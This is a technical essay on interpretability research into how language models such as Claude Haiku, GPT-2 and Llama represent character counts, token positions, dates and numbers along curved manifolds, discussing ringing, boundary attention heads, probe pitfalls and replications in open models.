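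Normalisation makes the problem worse. A transformer rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so making a vector longer helps less than one might expect. After rescaling, the positions along a straight line span an angle of at most 180°, however long the line was. A curve through several dimensions can keep its points separated even when they are all at a similar distance from the origin.

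At the other extreme, giving each count its own dimension would be wasteful. It would also make 41 as different from 42 as from 120, so a small error in the count could do as much harm as a large one. Haiku's curve is a compromise between these extremes.

### Ringing

The compromise affects how similar Haiku's count vectors are to one another. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls, turns negative, and then becomes positive again at larger distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing, and found it in the centroids, in the rows of the classification probe and in the directions of the ten features.

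A small example shows why the model makes 40 more similar to a distant count than to a closer one. In this example, 12 points lie on a circle, and each should have a similarity of 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to all the others. Vectors with exactly these similarities exist in 12 dimensions, but with only a few dimensions we have to approximate them.

The best approximation, in the sense of the smallest squared error, comes from the eigenvectors of the 12 × 12 matrix of similarities. An eigenvector here is a pattern across the 12 points, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the similarity that pattern accounts for. Because the similarity depends only on how far apart two points are, the patterns are waves that go round the circle a whole number of times. A wave with m turns has the eigenvalue

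λ = 1 + cos(30° × m)

This is 2 for the constant pattern (m = 0), 1.87 for one turn, 1.5 for two, 1 for three, and so on down to 0 for six. Waves with one to five turns come in pairs, a cosine and a sine. Keeping the five largest eigenvalues therefore keeps the constant and the waves with one and two turns. The inner product of two points d steps apart is then

(2 + 3.73 cos(30° × d) + 3 cos(60° × d)) / 12

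Dividing this by its value at d = 0 gives a cosine similarity. The table also shows the result for three dimensions, which keep only the constant and the waves with one turn.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Three dimensions | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

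In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero at three steps and is positive again at five. In the full 12 dimensions, the waves add up near each point and cancel everywhere else. Without the fastest waves, the cancellation is incomplete, which causes the ringing.

The three-dimensional version has no ringing, but it is less useful to the model because neighbours have a similarity of 0.91 and are hard to tell apart. Each extra pair of waves separates neighbours more sharply.

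In five dimensions, the 12 points lie on a curve that goes once round a circle in one plane while going twice round a circle in another. Plotted in three dimensions, the curve looks like a rippled circle. As in the earlier calculation, the extra turns that produce the ripples can help a linear probe read the value, even though they make the curve less straight.

Gurnee and colleagues did the same calculation with 150 points, also keeping five eigenvectors, and got the same pattern. They then tested how well waves describe the real curve. For any number of components, waves explained at most 10 percentage points less of the variance than PCA, which by definition finds the best components. Some gap is expected because regular waves can't match a curve whose resolution gets coarser at higher counts. In probes trained after layers 0 to 3, the similarities became more sharply peaked and the ringing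 grew stronger with each layer, as the calculation predicts for a count that becomes more precise.

They describe the rippled curve as "optimal", which is true for a chosen pattern of similarities and a chosen measure of error. This doesn't show that training optimises either of them, though the match with the real curve suggests that training does something close.

### Points on a sphere

A simulation in the same paper produces ripples without using eigenvectors. It places 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and arranges them in a ring, so that point 100 is next to point 1. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the ring and repels all the others. The researchers chose this range to match the probe's error of about 5 characters. The points move under these forces, with some friction, and a correction after each step keeps them on the sphere.

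They settle into a rippled curve whose similarities ring twice. Narrowing the attractive zone or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. (In the formula that the paper prints, the attraction falls to zero at three steps and becomes repulsion beyond that. If the code follows the formula, the zone that really attracts is narrower than six.)

In three dimensions the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) had reported curves of this shape for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century. Gurnee and colleagues also found curves of this shape in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables, and a similar rippled circle for the lengths of single tokens.

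The simulation shows that pulling neighbouring points together and pushing all others apart is enough to produce ripples. The curve made of waves is a better model of Haiku's curve, however, because a single linear map moves every point on it one step along. In the 12-point example, this map rotates the first circle by 30° and the second by 60°. Most curves from the simulation have no such map, but Haiku's curve does, and Haiku's attention heads use it.

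### Ripples in other smooth data

PCA can produce wave-shaped components from data that don't oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's demonstration of this on the kind of smooth signals that neuroscientists record. They warn that such components are compatible with many different explanations, since almost everything changes gradually over time or space.

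An older example comes from voting records. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often each pair voted differently in 2005. They gave weight mainly to small differences between members, and the map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis and his colleagues proved that curves like these arise whenever items have an order along a line and only the distances between close neighbours are reliable.

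A random walk of 150 steps through a space of thousands of dimensions has no structure except that successive positions are close together. PCA still puts about 61% of its variance in the first component and 91% in the first six, which is not much less than the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues found for Haiku's curve. Plots of the walk's components also show smooth, regular waves. A twisting curve in a PCA plot of the centroids is therefore weak evidence of an organised representation.

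The ringing is better evidence because it doesn't appear in the random walk, where the similarity between positions (measured from their average) turns negative as they move apart and never becomes positive again. Similarities calculated after projecting onto a few components would ring anyway, for the reason in the 12-point example. But the dictionary's features and the probe's rows both ring, and they came from training, not from PCA on the centroids. The replacement experiment doesn't depend on how a plot looks either.

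Karkada and colleagues explain ripples differently, by how often words occur together. In their theory for years, the similarity between two embeddings decays with the time between them, without ringing. A plot of the first three principal components still ripples, because the faster waves are smaller and PCA puts them in later components. This doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues mention the curves of Gurnee and colleagues as an example of what they want to explain, but their proofs concern words such as "1987" or "April". A character count isn't a word and has no co-occurrence statistics of its own, so the need to fit many distinct counts into a few dimensions seems the better explanation for Haiku.

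### The first attempt

Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and patching, partly to test whether they could do without sparse features, and made little progress. Looking back, they name three mistakes. They didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, and trained probes for quantities that mixed the width with the current position. They didn't expect the model to represent the width only on the line-break tokens. They also used one-dimensional regression probes.

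A probe can mislead because it targets the wrong variable, reads from the wrong place or assumes the wrong shape. The first two mistakes won't always show up as scores near zero, because quantities in a text are correlated and a probe can use one to predict another.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the test corpus. Suppose an activation held the character count along a straight line and no other information about the text's layout. With equal amounts of text at each width and lines that fill up completely, the best linear probes would score as follows:

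| Quantity the probe is trained to predict | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Character count | 1.00 |
| Share of the line already filled | 0.51 |
| Line width | 0.37 |
| Characters remaining | 0.07 |

A probe for the line width on an ordinary word could score 0.37 even if the model stored nothing about the width there, because high character counts occur only in wide texts. A researcher might mistake that score for a weak or noisy representation of the width and study it at the wrong tokens. A probe for the share of the line already filled would score even higher, at 0.51, although the activation contains only the character count and calculating the share also requires the width.

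Comparing texts that have the same count but different widths helps with these two mistakes. If the probe's width estimate doesn't differ between them, it was relying on the count. A more flexible probe doesn't help, because it would use the count more efficiently and might score a little higher, which would make the result more misleading.

A value probe for the character count, applied at the right tokens, scores 0.985 even though it assumes the wrong shape. A researcher who stopped there could have monitored the count accurately without learning that it lies on a curve.

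An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt strengthen or weaken each other. The researchers used one for the aluminum prompt to identify the relevant variables and the tokens on which to look for them. The graph contained separate features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one. Both fed into features for the distance to the line's end, which combined with features for the expected word "aluminum" to predict the line break. Several counting features were active at once, at different strengths, which suggested a curve.

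Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but reading the texts on which each one fired didn't reveal how they differed. The differences became clear only when they measured the features on the rewrapped corpus, where they knew every count and width exactly. A program can supply these labels for characters in a line, but they expect the same approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to quantify. They call their result more an existence proof than a general method.

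## How the character count is used to break lines, and whether open models do the same

Haiku has to compute its character count from the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues traced most of this computation to attention heads in the first two layers. Attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis.

At each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of vectors it computes from those tokens.

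### From tokens to characters

Averaging is a poor way to count, because the average of ten similar vectors is no longer than the average of three. Haiku's attention heads avoid this problem by putting their leftover attention on the last line break. In a simplified version, a head puts 5% of its attention on each token since the line break and the rest on the line break itself. The line break contributes nothing to the output, and each other token contributes a vector whose length, before weighting by attention, is its number of characters. The output therefore grows with the line, and after 42 characters its length is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1. This works for lines of up to 20 tokens, because 20 tokens at 5% each use all of the head's attention.

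The real heads are cruder, and each specialises in part of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe one of them, L0H1 in layer 0. For about the first four tokens, it attends only to the line break. The line must then be short, so the head increases support for counts of 5 to 20 characters and reduces it for counts of 30 to 80. Later it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its default estimate is 40 characters, based on about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. Among the tokens it attends to, those with fewer than four characters shift the estimate down towards 10 to 35, and those with five or more shift it above 40.

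The unfinished line from the aluminum prompt is "element with atomic number 13, also called". If each word or number forms one token with the space before it, and the comma is a separate token, the line has eight tokens of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters. L0H1 starts with an estimate of 40 characters. The tokens average 5.25 characters, so the correction moves the estimate up, towards the true count of 42. The line "If it is to be, it is" also has eight tokens, but only 21 characters. L0H1 starts from 40 again, and the short tokens pull the estimate down.

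Other heads do the same but shift their attention away from the line break at different points. Each layer 0 head's output lies almost along a ray, because it mostly moves between what the head writes for the line break and what it writes for other tokens. The sum of several heads' outputs can still bend. Suppose one head's output moves by (1, 0) over the first five tokens of a line and another's moves by (0, 1) over the next five. Their sum moves right and then up, and if the two movements overlap, the corner becomes a curve.

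Five heads in layer 0 are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the calculation but can also use the estimate from layer 0. Eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku also counts the characters between one line break and the next, and stores this line width on the line-break token. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that compare this width with the character count on the current token to detect whether the line is nearly full.

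An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more attention the earlier token gets. A boundary head's matrices rotate the curve of character counts relative to the curve of line widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full.

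A circle is enough to show how this works. Put the width k at an angle of 2k degrees and the count i at 2i degrees. Let the head turn every count forward by 10°, which is five characters. The dot product of the two unit vectors is then

cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

It peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. The last column of the table shows the result when the model stores both quantities as plain numbers and multiplies them.

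| Line width | Characters so far | Characters left | Product after rotation | Product of plain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.64 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 1.00 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | −0.17 | 4,500 |

The plain product of the character count and the line width is twice as large at 45 of 100 characters as at 45 of 50, even though the second line has only five characters left. Scaling or shifting the numbers first doesn't help much, because for a fixed width the product still changes at a constant rate with the count, so it can't peak just before the end of the line.

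Gurnee and colleagues correctly conclude that a comparison by rotation needs more than one dimension, but straight lines are slightly more useful than the table suggests. If the activation also has a coordinate that is always 1, a head can form the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k), whose dot product, i − k, depends only on the number of characters left. Because this product rises steadily as the line of text fills, a head that used it couldn't respond most strongly at a chosen distance from the end, whereas Haiku's boundary heads do.

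With a single circle the peak is very broad, and the product is still 0.98 when ten characters are left instead of five. In a plane where the curve turns six times as fast, the same difference lowers the product to 0.5, so the ripples in Haiku's curve sharpen the comparison. The Clock algorithm for addition also uses a rotation, but its angle depends on the second number, whereas a boundary head's rotation is fixed in its weights.

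To measure the alignment in Haiku, the researchers trained 150 probes for the line width, like those for the character count, and compared the two sets of directions. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity peaks at about 0.25, where count and width are equal. After one boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the peak rises to almost 1 and moves to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern. These figures are for clean probe directions, and real activations will match less closely because they are noisier.

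### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's output peaks at a certain number of remaining characters, so it can be the same on either side of the peak. One of Haiku's boundary heads responds about equally with 5 and with 17 characters left. Haiku has sets of about three such heads at several layers, and each head in a set rotates the curve by a different amount. One head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Their combined output distinguishes distances that a single head's output cannot.

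Each of these outputs is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions, which hold 92% of the variance for distances under 40 characters. The model builds its representation of the character count in the same way. After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that others must supply the curvature and then found them, which is decent evidence that they understood the mechanism.

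They also repeated their two causal tests on this smaller curve. Deleting its two dimensions affected Haiku's predictions mainly when the next token was a line break. At the end of the aluminum prompt, swapping in the average activation for a different number of remaining characters changed whether Haiku broke the line.

### The decision to break the line

About a third of the way through the model, Haiku has features for the distance to the end of the line, but they don't take the next word into account. Haiku decides whether to break the line in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at about 90% of the model's depth for every combination of characters remaining and next-token length, each from 1 to 15. The two quantities vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and each traces a curve that is only moderately bent. There is less reason to bend these curves because 15 values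 need less room than 150.

With this arrangement, the model can use a flat boundary to determine whether to break the line. On a plot with the characters remaining on the horizontal axis and the length of the next word, including its space, on the vertical axis, the diagonal separates the words that fit from those that don't. After "also called", 8 characters remain. The word "aluminum" needs 9, so it falls at (8, 9) and doesn't fit, while "tin" needs 4, so it falls at (8, 4) and fits. The model only has to read the difference between the two lengths along one direction.

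On real text, the boundary from the averages had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a random token before a line break had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a random token elsewhere. Some of the error comes from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word, because the labels used the actual next word.

The last step is therefore linear, although the earlier steps are not. A linear value probe applied at this depth would probably read the number of characters remaining much as the model does.

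A successful flat boundary shows that the decision can be read from the activation, but not that Haiku makes the decision this way. The dictionary features give some evidence that it does. The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt fires only when the next word would overrun the line. Other features fire when the next word just fits, and make a break less likely.

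### Disrupting the count with two characters

If the heads count from the last line break, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for other text that activated the counting heads and found git diffs, which list changes to source code. In git diffs, the string "@@" separates a header from the code, and some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead.

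They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads split their attention between the line break and the "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted a line break.

To test whether any odd string would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most made a line break somewhat less likely, but it remained the most likely token. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or came from code, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that received more attention from the heads also tended to change the prediction more. This is only a correlation, and strings from code may also affect the model in other ways.

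A second version of the test leaves less room for other explanations. The researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" changed its answer. But when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other piece, Haiku chose the other piece, as expected if the count restarts at "@@".

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one line width. It might use the longest line, or an average that favours recent ones. They also didn't study how Haiku handles documents whose line width changes, uncertainty about its own count, or several plausible next words of different lengths. They did compare its predictions with and without the earlier line breaks, and the results don't match the simple idea that Haiku gives the line break all the probability of the words that are too long to fit.

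### The count in open models

Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't check the study directly. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the first part of the study on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters. GPT-2 models of all sizes predicted at most 20% of the line breaks. Pythia-410m predicted 64%, although the largest GPT-2 is nearly four times its size. T-Tech suspects that the training text explains the gap. Gemma 2 models did best, at 71 to 78%.

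Linear value probes for the count did best at these layers:

| Model | Best layer | R² | Variance of the centroids in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

For Llama, an R² of 0.79 means a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with 4 or 5 for Haiku. Probe scores also don't reliably predict how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m has a slightly better probe than Pythia-410m but predicts only 36% of the breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a poor probe, yet the Gemma 3 models predict 64 to 75% of them.

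All of these documents had the same width, so a high count always meant the line was nearly over. The probes therefore can't distinguish a character count from a measure of the characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using 28 different widths.

The centroids of the stronger models follow a smooth path in the first three components, most cleanly in Llama and Qwen3. GPT-2's path is much less regular. The next three components, where Haiku has a second twisting curve, are less consistent in the open models and explain little of the variance. So the open models seem to have a simpler curve with fewer ripples, as one might expect if their counts are less precise.

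T-Tech also fitted a steady rotation to the first two components and found a period of about 155 characters, close to the width of the text, in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-2-9B. I give this little weight because the same fit on a random walk of 150 steps gives a period of about 184 with an R² of 0.98.

T-Tech's work supports the claim that models other than Haiku hold a readable character count in a few dimensions. It doesn't test the rest of the mechanism, because T-Tech didn't change any activations or look for boundary heads.

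### Training Llama towards an ideal helix

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) analyzed Llama-3.1-8B further in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Their linear probe peaked at the same layer, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. The first three components of the centroids account for 96.8% of the variance. Two of them rotate as the count grows, and the third rises almost steadily. This looks more like a real helix than a random walk does, because a random walk's third component goes up and down.

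They then deleted these three components at layer 5. At a line width of 150, this raised Llama's average line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect, so Llama uses these directions to break lines. Deleting the three directions that linear probes had found for the count and its rotation had little effect at widths up to 150, so the probes could read the count from directions that the model hardly needed.

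In the main experiment, Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights in layers 0 to 5 and kept Llama's own weights fixed. The training never used the model's output. It only pulled the average activation for each count v, as read by the three probes at layer 5, towards a point on an ideal helix:

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

The training also reduced the scatter of individual tokens around these averages. The helix now explained 93% of the variance in those three coordinates, up from 69%. Over widths up to 300, the average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on correct line breaks lowered the error further, to 4.6 characters, but the helix then explained only 73% of the variance. With five or more earlier lines to go by, the two trained versions' errors differed by only about 0.4 characters.

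The researchers call such results a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts, but their control experiments make me less sure that the helix itself causes them.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, on one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the straight axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
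| Llama's own centroids, in the helix coordinates | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training a single linear probe to read the right count gives 90% of the improvement. The helix adds another 0.6 characters. It hardly helps in the top three principal components, although those are the directions Llama depends on. Most of the gain seems to come from making the count more accurate, whatever its shape.

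Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original Llama lowers the error only to 12.9. Copying the 1,024 directions that changed most at layer 5 recovers about two thirds of the improvement, so the training must have changed more than the helix it targeted. The training also slightly reduced accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, from 65.4% to 62.5%.

The ideal shape doesn't extend far beyond the training range. For counts from 20 to 300, the trained model's fit drops from 93% to 34%, because the activations don't go round a second time.

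The shape mattered more in a parallel experiment on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama got 36.3% of these right, with offsets of up to 95 months. Training on ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised this to 73.3%, while training on evenly spaced points along a line raised it to 60.5%. Feucht and colleagues had already found that Llama needs those circles to add. For line-breaking, the new results confirm that Llama represents the character count along a curve and uses the subspace that contains it, but they don't show that Llama compares the count with the line width by rotation.

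### Counting down in a larger Llama

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) provides the closest test of that comparison in an open model. It studies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on requests such as writing a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 attend to the requested length, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches that length. One head is most active early in the sentence, another around the middle, and the third at the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

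The same heads are active when the model has to infer a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it random strings of equal length, each between backticks. They copied the activations from the closing backticks of two short strings onto those of two longer ones. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. So the activations on the closing backtick hold the target length, as those on the line break do in Haiku.

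The heads' keys for target lengths from 5 to 49 characters lie along a curve, and so do the queries for positions in the current string. In two of the heads, queries and keys match best when position and target length are about equal. In the third, early positions match longer targets. The query-key similarities also show ringing. The three heads share keys, so the differences in when they respond must come from their queries.

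This is good evidence that a second model compares lengths by aligning two curves. It is less independent than the other replications because Gurnee and Ameisen also led the work on Haiku. The tasks didn't include line-breaking, and the description of the curves is based on similarities and plots, without an intervention on the curves themselves.

To see where else the model uses these heads, the researchers searched 10,000 samples of ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled the end of a counted sentence. They found the last tokens of tweets quoted in news articles, the ends of DNA sequences and hashes, and the ends of cells in text tables. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show the variety of uses but not how common each one is.

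## Token positions, places, dates and magnitudes: curves that linear probes still read

Unlike Haiku, which has to work out the number of characters in a line, GPT-2 receives each token's position directly. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time and has a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the token's embedding before the first layer. Yedidia showed in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023) that these vectors form a helix. A straight line could also have encoded position, with one entry of the vector set to 0, 1, 2 and so on.

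### The position helix in GPT-2

Yedidia applied PCA to the 768-dimensional position vectors of GPT-2 small. Three components hold 90% of the variance, and in those three the positions wind steadily along a helix from the start of the text to its end, except for the first and last positions, which lie off the curve. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted, from OpenAI and Stanford, have a clear helix, while GPT-2-XL's curve is only roughly helical. In the OpenAI models, the first hundred or so positions are more spread out than the rest and extend partly into other dimensions.

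The 90% alone is weak evidence, because three components would also hold about 83% of a random walk's variance. But others had already noticed that individual entries of the vectors look like sine waves, and that the similarity between positions rises and falls periodically, like the ringing in Haiku's count vectors. A helix explains both observations, while a random walk doesn't explain the periodic similarity.

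Yedidia couldn't say why training prefers this shape. Readers suggested that many patterns in text depend on the distance between tokens rather than their positions. On a helix, a single rotation and shift moves every position the same number of steps, so an attention head could look a fixed number of tokens back with one set of weights. A shift along a straight line does the same, so this can't be the whole reason. Normalisation may explain the rest because it makes differences in vector length less useful, as with Haiku's character count. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near-ish the surface of a ...*, found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which is consistent with the normalisation explanation but doesn't test it.

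Replacing the position vectors in each group of ten neighbouring positions with their average hardly changes GPT-2 small's output, so the model doesn't need the exact points on the helix to find the previous token. Heads in the early layers write a second position signal into the residual stream, which forms another helix in almost the same three dimensions. The heads that attend to the previous token use a query roughly parallel to this curve at the current token, so tokens further along the curve score higher. The model can't attend to later tokens, and these heads also lower the current token's score, so the previous token scores highest. The heads are reading position along a straight line, which works because the line only has to match the curve over a short stretch.

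### What a slow bend costs a linear probe

A value probe has to cover the whole range with one straight reading, so its score depends on how far the curve turns. Suppose evenly spaced values lie on an arc of a circle that covers an angle θ, with no noise. The best probe then has

R² = 12c² / v

where c = 2 sin(θ/2)/θ² − cos(θ/2)/θ and v = 1/2 − sin(θ)/(2θ).

| Part of the circle | Best R² |
|---|---|
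| Quarter | 0.999 |
| Half | 0.986 |
| Three quarters | 0.90 |
| Whole | 0.61 |

A linear probe can read a quantity from an open, slowly turning curve almost as well as from a straight line. On a half circle, increasing the quantity moves the activation in opposite directions at the two ends, yet the probe loses less than 2% of the variance. Most of the loss comes as the curve closes, because its two ends then meet.

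### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) report the best-known linear readings of such quantities in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama 2 models and saved the activation on the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. For comparison, they also trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives R² on held-out names, using activations from 60% of the way through the model.

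| What the probe predicts | Names | 7B, linear | 7B, hidden layer | 70B, linear | 70B, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
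| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable", because the hidden layer barely helped. The second, weaker claim is safer because this comparison can't rule out a gradual bend. Even on a half circle, a perfect nonlinear probe could gain only 0.014 over a linear one. The hidden layer helped in all three model sizes only on the world map dataset, by 0.015 to 0.020. A gradual bend could produce a gain of that size, but so could other things. Most of the unexplained variance must have another cause, probably gaps in what the models know, since the larger models score higher and the obscure place names of New York score lowest.

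The coordinates might also come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose Llama represented only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could map each direction to that country's average latitude and longitude, which would put every town in the middle of the right country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country, state, century or decade out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other names whose predictions landed closer to the true point, so guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. In the 70B model, the score for places around the world rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was left out. For historical figures, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when their century was left out.

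The probes tended to put unseen countries in the right direction from their neighbours but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. They also tried probes on only the largest principal components, and as they added components, rank correlation with the true values rose much faster than R². A curve with uneven spacing would produce this gap, because rank correlation depends only on order, while R² also depends on spacing.

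Gurnee and Tegmark point out that none of this shows that Llama uses the coordinates. They therefore looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held this neuron at different values in prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", the decade the model predicted changed for all three works they tried. So the neuron affects the model's output, but one neuron and three prompts are a small sample, and nobody changed the position along the probe's whole direction.

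Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and describes each place as a combination of the nearest ones, rather than by its position on two straight axes. This would resemble the ten overlapping features that cover Haiku's character count. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returned to their data with a probe that doesn't fix the quantity in advance. The probe looks for smooth functions of the release date that a linear map can read from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, and treats them as the coordinates of a curve. So the activations from which a value probe reads a date also contain other functions of that date. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looks for time and place in finished text embeddings, which doesn't require access to a model's layers.

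### When a curve has the shape of the concept

If a model can curve its representation of a quantity in many ways, researchers need a way to tell whether a given curve represents that quantity. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* starts by defining a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For years of the twentieth century, the distance is the number of years between them. For calendar dates, it is the shorter way around the year, so 31 December is next to 1 January.

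Modell and his colleagues then make two assumptions. The first is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that a small change in the value makes only a small change in the direction. For any closed and bounded set of values, the directions then form a shape with the same topology as the concept. A range of years gives a curve with two ends that never crosses itself, and the calendar gives a loop. The curve can still bend and stretch by any amount.

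The second assumption concerns distance. For nearby values, the cosine similarity between their directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. Write the similarity as g(d²), with g(0) = 1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

when d is small. Each short step along the curve therefore has a length of √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up the steps shows that the length of the curve between any two values is proportional to the distance between them in the concept. The similarity of distant values can do anything, including ring. One should therefore measure distance along the curve and not straight across it.

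Modell and colleagues studied year tokens in GPT-2 small, using activations that Engels and colleagues had cleaned with a sparse autoencoder. The years fall along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve reached 0.99. The scale makes the step from 1998 to 1999 nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after equal spacing had failed to fit, so it describes the curve well but hasn't been confirmed by an independent test.

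Uneven spacing of this kind reduces a value probe's accuracy only slightly. A linear fit from log(2019 − year) to the year would still give an R² of 0.95.

Dates and colours form loops in the embeddings of an OpenAI text-embedding model. For dates, distances along the loop match the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. The match between colours and the colour wheel is weaker. Both results depend on keeping only the first few principal components. The discarded components also had clear structure, so the model's full representation of distance is probably richer than a simple circle.

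They also suggest a reason for bending other than noise. Later layers first apply linear maps to the activation. If years lie on a straight line, those maps can only produce a multiple of the year plus a constant. If the curve also has coordinates that vary as the square and cube of the year, the same maps can produce any cubic function of the year, such as one that peaks in the 1960s. On this account, a linear value probe succeeds when the year itself is one of the functions that linear maps can produce from the curve. The curve's topology doesn't guarantee this, as the calendar loop shows.

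### Is the number line logarithmic?

Researchers disagree about how language models space numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that larger numbers are squeezed together, as they are in human intuition. They gave the models a few examples such as "5=5", followed by a new number and an equals sign, and recorded the activation at that last equals sign. The numbers came in groups: 1 to 20, then about 40 numbers around 100, 40 around 1,000, and so on. They projected the activations onto one line and measured β, the factor by which the gap between groups grows at each step. β would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced and 1 if they were spaced logarithmically.

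They chose the line with PCA and, separately, with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the numbers as labels to find a direction along which the activations vary with them.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
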